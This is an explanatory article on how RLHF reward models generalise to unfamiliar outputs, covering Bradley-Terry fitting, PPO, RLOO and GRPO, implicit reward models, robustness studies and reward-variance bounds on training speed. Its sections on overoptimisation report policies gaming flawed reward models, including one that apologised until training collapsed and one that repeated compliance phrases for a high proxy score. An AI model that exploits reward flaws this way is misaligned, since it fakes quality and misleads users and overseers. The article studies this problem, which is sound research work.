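# How reward models behave on unfamiliar outputs, and what this does to the speed and safety of RLHF

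## How RLHF trains a language model against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce outputs that this network scores highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the modern form of the method to 2017 work on agents playing Atari games. The best-known recipe for using RLHF on language models came with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT followed it closely.

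RLHF uses the second network because reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number for how good an outcome was, and ordinary text comes without one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process that lacks only a reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new state is the old text with that token appended. Nothing in this process measures whether the finished answer was helpful, so developers have to learn a reward from data.

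### From demonstrations to a reward model

Given the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue," a model fresh from pretraining on web text may well continue with more questions of the same kind. Developers therefore first fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. InstructGPT used about 10,000 demonstrations. The resulting model answers the question and serves as the *initial policy*, usually written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y|x)$ over outputs $y$ for each prompt $x$.

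Next, the model generates several answers to the prompt about the sky, and labellers rank them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers for each of some 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Each pair has a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$.

The *reward model* is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

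$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means that people should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Fitting the reward model by maximum likelihood on the dataset $D$ of comparisons gives the loss

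$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

This loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change it. The loss averages only over pairs that somebody compared, so the score for an answer unlike any in $D$ depends on how the network happens to generalise.

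### Maximising the score

In the last stage the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts here. The score is the *proxy reward*, since it stands in for the *true reward*, the quantity people actually want raised. The standard objective is the expected proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

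$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The penalty is the KL divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over answers sampled from the current policy, measured in nats. An answer about 148 times as likely as it was at the start has a log-ratio of 5, so it needs an extra $5\beta$ of reward to offset the penalty, which is a small amount when $\beta$ is small.

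*Policy gradient* methods climb this objective using samples, because nobody can sum over every possible answer. They rest on the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the gradient of the expected reward into an expectation that a computer can estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

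The algorithm samples some answers, finds the direction in parameter space that makes each one more likely, and moves the parameters along these directions in proportion to the scores. Raw scores give a noisy gradient estimate, so practical algorithms first subtract a *baseline*, roughly the score an average answer to this prompt would get. Since $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]=0$, a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The score minus the baseline is the *advantage*. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

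PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, gets its baseline from another network, the value function. This network predicts from a partial answer how much reward is still to come, so PPO can compute a separate advantage for each token. PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch of answers. To limit how much those steps change the model, it tracks the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the direction favoured by the token's advantage, the token contributes no further gradient.

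RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the average score of the other answers as the baseline for each, so it needs no value function. If four answers score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the best one has an advantage of 2 − 0.67 = 1.33, and every token in it gets that advantage.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, also compares answers within a group. It subtracts the group's mean score, divides by the group's standard deviation and keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update. Under GRPO, the best of the four answers has an advantage of 1.63. If all four scores shrink tenfold, that advantage stays the same, while RLOO's drops to 0.13. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the absolute scale of scores as irrelevant under GRPO, though a group whose scores are all equal still provides no training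 signal. Lambert explains that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the updates on prompts where the answers' scores barely differ, so a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step.

The three algorithms also apply the KL penalty in different places. PPO subtracts it from the reward at each token, RLOO subtracts the total for the whole answer from that answer's score, and GRPO usually adds it to the loss as a separate term.

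### Best-of-N and the tilted policy

A reward model can improve outputs without any further training of the policy. In *best-of-N* sampling, the initial policy produces $N$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest proxy reward. This puts pressure on the reward model too, but the pressure has a ceiling. No answer can become more than $N$ times as likely as before, and the KL divergence from the initial policy is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$. That comes to 1.8 nats for $N=16$ and only 5.9 for $N=1000$. (With no ties, an answer at quantile $u$ of the score distribution becomes $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely, and averaging the logarithm of that factor gives the formula.)

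The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution as well. Put the reward inside the logarithm and, for each prompt, the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big),\qquad \pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the *tilted policy*: the initial policy with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its scaled score.

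The exponential reweights answers severely. With $\beta=0.1$, a lead of one point in reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An answer that the initial policy produced 22,000 times less often than its usual one therefore becomes just as likely if it scores one point higher, even though the reward model may never have been trained on anything like it. Training takes a finite number of gradient steps and generally stops short of $\pi^*$. How far it gets, and by what route, depends on the scores the policy's outputs receive during training.

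### A reward model on moving ground

Developers fit the reward model on one distribution of answers and then use it on another, which shifts with every update. Suppose labellers mildly preferred explanations of the sky that contained an everyday comparison, and most of the answers they saw had one comparison or none. The reward model learns to score comparisons highly. Answers with six comparisons were too rare under the initial policy to appear in the data, so the labellers never had a chance to reject them. The reward model may still give these answers the highest scores, in which case training makes them common.

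The usual tests of reward models can miss this. They report *accuracy*, the share of output pairs in a fixed collection that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that RLHF applies the reward model only to the training prompts and to outputs sampled from the current policy (*on-policy* outputs). Accuracy can mislead if the benchmark's outputs came from elsewhere. Lambert describes the common precaution of collecting comparisons on outputs from the latest checkpoint of the model in training. This helps at the start of a run but cannot cover answers that the policy only begins to produce later.

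How fast the proxy reward rises doesn't determine whether the true reward rises with it. A reward model could rank every pair of answers correctly but score them only a thousandth of a point apart, and the policy would improve very slowly. Another could rank the answers in the wrong order with wide gaps between their scores, and the policy would get worse quickly. *Overoptimisation* falls between these extremes. It is the stage at which the proxy reward is still rising but the true reward has begun to fall.

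To detect that stage, an experimenter has to measure the true reward, often on thousands of outputs from each of many checkpoints. Human ratings on that scale are slow and expensive, so many researchers treat the scores of a strong reward model, called the *gold reward model*, as the true reward. The gold model labels pairs of outputs, a separate proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. The gold model then scores the policy's outputs at each checkpoint, which shows the gap between the proxy and gold reward curves at negligible cost.

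The arrangement cleanly measures how far a learned reward drifts from the reward behind its labels, but it gives much less information about how far the gold model drifts from people. The gold model is also trained on a limited set of outputs, and the policy may produce outputs unlike those. If the gold and proxy models have similar architectures and training data, they can make the same errors, and an output that exploits a shared error will look like a real improvement. Gold labels are also more consistent than human ones. Lambert lists ways in which people depart from any fixed scoring function: their preferences shift over a long labelling session, they respond to how the choices appear on the screen, and they disagree with one another. Gold-model experiments are therefore good evidence about the mechanism, but the gold score may start to fall earlier or later than human readers would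 notice a decline.

### What "variance" means here

The speed of learning depends on a quantity that Razin and colleagues call *reward variance*. For one prompt and one policy, it is the variance of the proxy reward over the answers that the policy produces:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Reward variance measures how far apart the scores of two independently sampled answers tend to be, as the right-hand side shows. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them. Changing the policy changes the reward variance even if the reward model stays the same, because different answers become probable. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so comparing the variances of different reward models makes sense only after putting their scores on a common scale.

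Reinforcement-learning papers more often use "variance" for the noise in a gradient estimate, which comes from sampling a few answers instead of averaging over all of them. Sampling a thousand answers instead of four reduces this noise, and so does a good baseline. Neither changes the reward variance, which is a property of the whole distribution of answers. Low reward variance slows learning even when the gradient is exact.

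*Ensemble disagreement* is the spread of the scores that different reward models give the same answer. To measure it, researchers can train five reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, then score the answer with all five after removing the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free. They read a wide spread as a sign that the comparisons did not settle how good that answer is. Disagreement differs from reward variance, which measures how much one model's scores vary across answers. If all five models give identical scores to each answer, but those scores vary widely between answers, reward variance is high and there is no disagreement. Each model can also give near-identical scores to everything the policy usually produces, while the five models' scores for a rare answer differ sharply.

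### Learned rewards in 2026

RLHF is now one component of *post-training*, the work that turns a pretrained network into a usable assistant. Much of the growth in post-training has been in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code against tests. Lambert reports that developers using such rewards often turn off the KL penalty. Developers still use learned reward models for qualities that no program can check. The final stage of training for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with preference-based reward models for general requests.

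A rubric lists criteria for one particular prompt, such as "uses only words a ten-year-old would know". A language model acting as judge scores the answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of these scores. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning beyond checkable tasks but make it depend strongly on the judge's quality. Developers often write rubrics by comparing good and bad answers they already have, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) warns that such rubrics may work poorly on unfamiliar kinds of answers.

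A rubric also does not guarantee a spread of scores. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 4,000 prompts with rubric rewards, and its average over three instruction-following benchmarks rose from 49.1 to 50.5. In a second version, another model compared two of the policy's answers to each prompt and added a requirement to the prompt whenever it could not distinguish their quality. This version averaged 52.0.

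## What preference data settles about the reward and what it leaves open

Suppose many labellers compare two explanations of why the sky is blue, and 73% of them choose answer A over answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this determines one number, the difference in reward $r(A)-r(B)=\log(0.73/0.27)\approx 1$. If labellers also compare B with C, adding the two differences gives the difference between A and C, which nobody compared directly. Chains of comparisons link answers into groups in this way, and the data determine the difference in reward between any two answers in the same group.

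Preference data do not determine the score gap between groups of answers that no comparison links. If labellers compared answers D and E only with each other, adding 10 to both scores leaves the fit equally good. In training, however, the extra 10 makes the tilted policy multiply the probability of D and E, relative to A, B and C, by $e^{10/\beta}$. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt also leaves the loss unchanged, but this does not affect training, because the constant cancels out of the advantages and is absorbed into $Z(x)$. Since the constant can differ between prompts, scores for different prompts are not comparable, which is why Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, describe Bradley-Terry scores as meaningful only within one prompt.

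There can also be little evidence for the size of the reward gaps. Many preference datasets contain only one label per pair. A network that ranks every training pair correctly can always lower its loss by widening all the gaps, so no finite gaps minimise the loss. Their final size then depends largely on when the developers stop training and whether they penalise large weights.

A neural network computes every score with the same weights, so each label also changes the scores of answers that nobody compared. A simple model shows which scores change and in which direction.

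### Rewards that are linear in features

Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of numbers describing an answer (its *features*), and let the reward be a weighted sum of them, $r(x,y)=w\cdot\phi(x,y)$. The final layer of an ordinary reward model has this form, with the network's internal state as the features. Write $d_i$ for the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected answer in comparison $i$. With $n$ comparisons, the loss and its gradient are

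$$\mathcal{L}(w)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma(w\cdot d_i),\qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}(w)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(-w\cdot d_i)\,d_i.$$

The training loss depends on the weights $w$ only through the products $w\cdot d_i$, where $d_i$ is the difference in features between the two answers in pair $i$. If a direction $v$ is orthogonal to every $d_i$, adding any multiple of $v$ to $w$ changes no prediction about the training pairs. More labels on pairs whose differences are also orthogonal to $v$ would not help to choose between $w$ and the altered weights. Gradient descent never moves $w$ along $v$ either, so that component keeps its initial value. The data determine the reward gap between two new answers only if the difference in their features is a linear combination of the $d_i$.

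For a numerical case, let the first feature be the number of correct steps in an explanation and the second its length in hundreds of words. Suppose that in every pair one answer had one more correct step and 100 more words than the other, and that labellers chose it 73% of the time. The two answers always differ by $(1,1)$, so the data fix $w_1+w_2=1$ and nothing else. Both of these reward models fit perfectly:

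| | Weights $(w_1,w_2)$ | Familiar answer: 2 steps, 200 words | Padded answer: 1 step, 600 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1.2, −0.2) | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Model B | (0.3, 0.7) | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Models A and B have the same loss, the same accuracy and the same score for the familiar answer, but A scores the padded answer below the familiar one and B scores it above. With $\beta=0.5$, the padded answer becomes 55 times rarer relative to the familiar one under the tilted policy for model A, and 148 times more common under the one for model B.

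Gradient descent from $w=(0,0)$ can move only along $(1,1)$, so it ends at $(0.5,0.5)$ and gives the padded answer a reward of 3.5, well above the familiar answer's 2.0. If the second feature measures length in tens of words instead, the same data and procedure give the padded answer about 5.9. When two features explain the labels equally well, the one that varies over a larger numerical range contributes most of the learned difference in reward. A pretrained network that represents length or formatting strongly could therefore produce a reward model that relies on these cues, even if the labellers cared only about correctness.

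Pairs with equal numbers of correct steps but different lengths would separate the two models. When one answer is 100 words longer, model A predicts that people choose it 45% of the time and model B predicts 67%. About fifty labels would usually be enough to tell these rates apart. A dataset with only a handful of such pairs would constrain the weight on length loosely. An error of 0.2 in that weight changes the predicted reward gap by 0.2 points between answers 100 words apart and by 2 points between answers 1,000 words apart. Developers who don't know which features were correlated in their data can still look for answers on which equally accurate reward models disagree.

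### When the reward model has the wrong form

More varied data would remove this ambiguity, but it cannot fix a reward model that is unable to represent the true reward. Suppose the true reward of an explanation with $k$ everyday comparisons is $2k-k^2/2$, which peaks at $k=2$, and the reward model can fit only a straight line in $k$. On answers with no comparison or one, the best line rises by 1.5 per comparison and fits perfectly, but it gives an answer with six comparisons a score of 9, while the true reward is −6. On answers with three or four comparisons, the best line falls by 1.5 per comparison.

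So the best reward model of a given form depends on which policy wrote the answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes more generally that RLHF with a fixed reward model may not reach the best policy, even with unlimited labels and unlimited reinforcement learning. On this account, overoptimisation comes from combining a misspecified reward model with covariate shift, a change in the inputs the model scores. This is a reason to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Large networks can represent far more than straight lines, so for them missing data about six comparisons probably matters more than an inability to fit a curve.

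### Explicit and implicit reward models

The way a network turns its internal state into a score also affects what it learns from a comparison. Rearranging the formula for the tilted policy expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from every comparison. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, uses this to do without a separate reward model. It uses $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The language model is then also an *implicit* reward model, as opposed to an *explicit* one, which is a network with a scoring layer.

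Both kinds can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss, but earlier work had found that implicit models usually rank unfamiliar answers less accurately. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace much of the difference to their reliance on particular tokens. For an explicit model with fixed internal states $h$, one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ changes the score of a new answer $\bar y$ by

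$$\Delta r(\bar y)=\eta\,\sigma\big(r(y_r)-r(y_c)\big)\; h(\bar y)\cdot\big(h(y_c)-h(y_r)\big).$$

Training on a comparison raises a new answer's score if the new answer's internal state has a larger inner product with the chosen answer's state than with the rejected answer's. Pretrained networks tend to have similar internal states for sentences with similar meanings, so what the reward model learns about an answer carries over to its paraphrases.

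An implicit reward is a sum of token log-probabilities, so the update acts on specific tokens. Suppose the answers are single words, with "Yes" chosen and "No" rejected. The difference in their log-probabilities depends only on the output layer's weights for those two words, and training changes only those weights. The weights for "Sure" and "Nope" do not change, so these two words keep equal rewards. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. An explicit model trained on the same comparisons can rank such pairs correctly if the internal states separate good answers from bad ones.

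With longer answers, training can even lower the reward of a paraphrase of the chosen answer and raise the reward of a paraphrase of the rejected one. This is because raising the probability of one token takes probability from the alternatives at that position, including the words a paraphrase would use.

To test this, Razin and colleagues took prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement, and wrote four agreeing answers, labeled as chosen, and four disagreeing ones, labeled as rejected. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

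A larger experiment used ordinary preference data and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The training data were UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat comparisons, or RewardMATH, which consists of mathematics. Average accuracies were as follows:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held out from the same collection | 75.2% | 64.6% |
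| General chat | Same collection, answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held out from the same collection | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did much better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, the implicit models scored ten points higher, which the token mechanism does not explain. Training on mathematics did not help either kind judge chat and code.

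A rival explanation was that an implicit model must learn to write good answers to recognise them, and writing them is often harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than the explicit model, but could not produce a single valid cycle. The researchers' proofs assume fixed internal states, but they trained the whole network in their experiments and still found the predicted sensitivity to wording.

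### The accuracy gap

All these accuracies depend on where the answers come from. Let $\mathrm{Acc}_\mu(r)$ be the probability that the reward model ranks two answers sampled from $\mu$ as the true reward does, counting a tie in its scores as half. The loss of accuracy from optimisation is

$$\Delta(\pi)=\mathrm{Acc}_{\mu_D}(r)-\mathrm{Acc}_{\pi}(r),$$

where $\mu_D$ is the source of the training answers and $\pi$ the optimised policy. The first term should use held-out pairs, so that memorised labels do not inflate it.

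A positive gap may arise only because training narrows the policy's range, which makes the two answers in a pair more alike and harder for any judge to rank. The gap can also be small when the reward model makes serious errors. For example, if nearly every explanation of the sky now contains six comparisons, the reward model may rank these explanations correctly on their other merits while scoring all of them above better ones with a single comparison. Detecting this requires pairs that each contain an old output and a new one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the error as the average absolute difference between learned and true reward on the current policy's outputs. That measure would reflect the overscoring, but it needs a convention for setting the reward's additive constant, which preference comparisons don't determine.

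Either way, somebody has to judge the policy's new outputs. Many studies avoid this cost by altering answers that already have labels.

### Accuracy and confidence on altered outputs

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model trained on English summaries and translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% on the English originals, 70.3% with translated source texts, 65.7% with translated summaries and 64.4% with both. Unfamiliar answers thus lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. This is a problem for RLHF, because training changes the answers but not the prompts.

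They also measured *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 73% of its rankings with a score gap of 1 are correct. To compute the expected calibration error, they sorted pairs into bins by confidence and averaged the mismatch between confidence and accuracy across bins. This error rose from 14.5% on the originals to 20.0% with translated summaries.

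In another test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced a growing share of words at random. At first, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. Once the damage was heavy, confidence fell sharply too, and calibration became better than on the original text. This improvement offers little reassurance about RLHF, because random damage turns an answer into nonsense that has no particular reason to score well, whereas a policy in training moves towards whatever earns high scores.

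Later reward models score much higher on standard tests but remain fragile. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took ten of the best models on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and tested them on its pairs after altering these in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. The edits ranged from typos and paraphrases to deliberately distracting text, and some pushed accuracy below 50%. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution had its final answer in a box, while every incorrect one had it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Among the scoring-layer models, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits, so the top model on a leaderboard may not be the most reliable.

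Some of these edits produce text too strange for a policy to write, but paraphrasing does not. When Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in the standard way, paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by 5 to 12 points, depending on the category. On chat pairs, the drop averaged 15.3 points over all edits. They then trained a second model with a penalty for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. Its average drop on chat pairs was 7.9 points, but it was 3.1 points less accurate than the first model on the unaltered pairs. In the linear model, such a penalty shrinks the weights along directions in which paraphrases differ, including directions where the comparisons did not determine the weights.

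### Surface cues

Edits show that scores depend on superficial features, but they don't show how a reward model comes to rely on them. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied this by training the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two human preference datasets. Each pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets, so they could compare the model's success on that pair with and without training on it. They also annotated every answer with 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and examined which ones predicted success.

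On new pairs, the reward models relied on simple cues. They favoured longer and more complex answers, and preferred compliance to refusal. Where people had preferred the short answer or the refusal, the models generally ranked the pair correctly only after training on it. Memorising these exceptions lowers the training loss without weakening the rule the model applies to other pairs, so high accuracy on the training pairs is weak evidence that it has learned when brevity is better.

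In one of the datasets, whose answers came from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model had written the answer. The reward models had learned the style of the better-liked language models. Recognising which model wrote an answer improves accuracy on a benchmark that mixes many models' outputs, but in RLHF every output comes from the same policy, so this source of accuracy largely disappears. These results are associations between features and success, and Verhoeven and colleagues did not intervene on the reward models' internal workings. They reached the same conclusions in a scaled-down version of the study with a larger model.

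Reinforcement learning can amplify a cue of this kind until it dominates the policy's outputs. Huang and colleagues describe a run in which the reward model had been unintentionally trained to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more, until training collapsed. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an extreme case from another over-optimised model. Asked for an example of a company that gives back to its community, the model named none and repeated phrases about ensuring compliance, trust and integrity. The proxy reward was 7.1 and the gold reward was −0.9. Both cases were hand-picked, so they show how large the errors can get but not how often they occur.

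### Calibration on the policy's own outputs

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured how reliable a reward was during reinforcement learning. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems. The reward came from a 26-billion-parameter model, built on Qwen3.8-27B, that estimated the probability that the final answer was correct. This model never had access to the reference answers, which they used only to check its estimates. They calibrated the estimates before training on 1,024 labelled solutions by other language models, and kept the reward fixed during training.

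Across 25,600 of the policy's own solutions, the expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for verdicts from the same underlying model's ordinary next-token probabilities. The difference between estimated and actual correctness stayed stable over the 100 training steps. Calibration on other models' solutions therefore transferred to this policy and lasted through a short run. This is a favourable case, because correctness in mathematics is much better defined than the qualities reward models usually learn from comparisons.

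The choice of problems mattered even here. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the initial policy mostly failed, the reward model's average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of the solutions were correct.

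## How reward variance sets the speed of learning

A policy gradient update depends on how much the scores of the policy's answers differ. If every explanation of the sky that the policy writes scores 0.6, all the advantages are zero and training changes nothing, even if a far better explanation exists. When the scores differ only slightly, the policy changes slowly, and a short calculation gives the limit on its speed.

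### The gradient for a single prompt

The simplest policy has one adjustable number $\theta_y$, a *logit*, for each possible answer $y$ to the prompt, and its probabilities are $\pi(y)=e^{\theta_y}/\sum_{y'}e^{\theta_{y'}}$. Raising $\theta_y$ increases $\pi(y)$ at the rate $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))$ and lowers the probability of every other answer $y'$ at the rate $\pi(y)\pi(y')$. Writing $V=\sum_y\pi(y)r(y)$ for the expected reward, these effects add up to

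$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big).$$

The gradient barely changes the logit of a rare answer, however high its score. Adding up the sizes of all the components gives

$$\sum_y\Big|\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_y}\Big|=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big|r(y)-V\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]},$$

because an average of absolute deviations never exceeds their root mean square. The ordinary (Euclidean) length of the gradient is no larger than this sum, so it too is at most the standard deviation of the reward. For four equally likely answers that score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.61. With a KL penalty, the same bound holds for the penalised reward $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, which equals the plain reward at the start of training.

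A language model builds its answers token by token from shared weights, so its gradient is more complicated. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for rewards between −1 and 1

$$\|\nabla_\theta V\|\;\le\;6LJ\cdot\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]^{1/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and $J$ is the largest factor by which a small change in the weights can change the logits for the next token. The proof separates answers whose reward is within $c$ of the mean from those further away. The nearby answers contribute at most $2LJc$ to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the distant answers have total probability at most $\mathrm{Var}/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4LJ\,\mathrm{Var}/c^2$. Setting $c=\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$ gives the bound.

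The exponent of one third comes from this way of dividing up the answers. A more direct argument uses $V$ as a baseline, so that $\nabla V=\mathbb{E}[(r-V)\nabla\log\pi]$. Each token adds at most $2J$ to the length of $\nabla\log\pi$, so the length of the gradient is at most $2LJ$ times the standard deviation of the reward. This bound is tighter and has the same form as the one for separate logits.

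PPO maximises a clipped version of the objective, but low reward variance still slows its learning. Razin, Zhou and colleagues show that PPO's gradient differs from the plain one by at most $(12LJ/\epsilon)$ times the total variation distance between the current policy and the policy that sampled the batch, where $\epsilon$ is the clipping margin. This distance is zero at the first step on every batch and usually stays small, since PPO is designed to limit it.

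### From a small gradient to a slow run

A proof that training will be slow has to show both that the gradient starts small and that it cannot grow too quickly. If the gradient doubled with every unit of time, it would grow from one millionth to one in only 20 units.

Razin and colleagues supplied that limit in 2025, in their paper on reward models as teachers. They consider *gradient flow*, in which the weights move continuously at a speed equal to the gradient. As the weights move, the reward variance changes too. Without the KL penalty, its gradient is $\mathbb{E}[(r-V)^2\,\nabla\log\pi]$, since the term that comes from the change in $V$ averages to zero. The length of this gradient is at most $2LJ\cdot\mathrm{Var}$. Multiplying it by the speed of the weights gives an inequality of the form

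$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{Var}\;\le\;24\,L^2J^2\;\mathrm{Var}^{4/3},$$

which also holds with the KL penalty if $\mathrm{Var}$ stands for the variance of the penalised reward, averaged over the training prompts. The growth rate relative to the current variance is then at most $24L^2J^2\,\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$, which is itself small when the variance is small. Exponential growth would need a relative rate that stays constant. In geometric terms, low variance flattens the objective's curvature as well as its slope, so the policy cannot quickly slide off the flat region.

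Solving the inequality limits how far the weights can travel, and hence how much any expected reward can change. Let $t_\delta$ be the time until the expected reward for some prompt has risen by $\delta$. Then

$$t_\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\min\{1-e^{-\delta/9},\;1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

The variance on the right is the variance of the proxy reward, averaged over the training prompts. The reward that rises by $\delta$ can be any function with values between −1 and 1, including the true reward, because weights that have hardly moved cannot have changed the policy's answers much. The proof limits changes in both directions, so low variance in the proxy reward also slows any fall in the true reward.

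A thousandfold reduction in variance makes the guaranteed minimum time ten times longer. For policies with separate logits, Razin and colleagues prove a stronger bound with exponent $-1/2$, so this reduction makes the minimum time about 32 times longer. Applying the same steps to the tighter gradient bound above gives the exponent $-1/2$ for neural networks too.

The theorem describes how training time scales, but its bound is too weak to forecast how long training will take. For answers of 1,000 tokens, with $J=1$, a variance of one millionth, a target gain of 0.5 and a small $\beta$, the minimum time is about $7\times10^{-7}$. That is less than a single step of plain gradient ascent at a learning rate of one millionth. The bound is this weak because the factor $L^2J^2$ allows for every token pushing the weights in the same direction.

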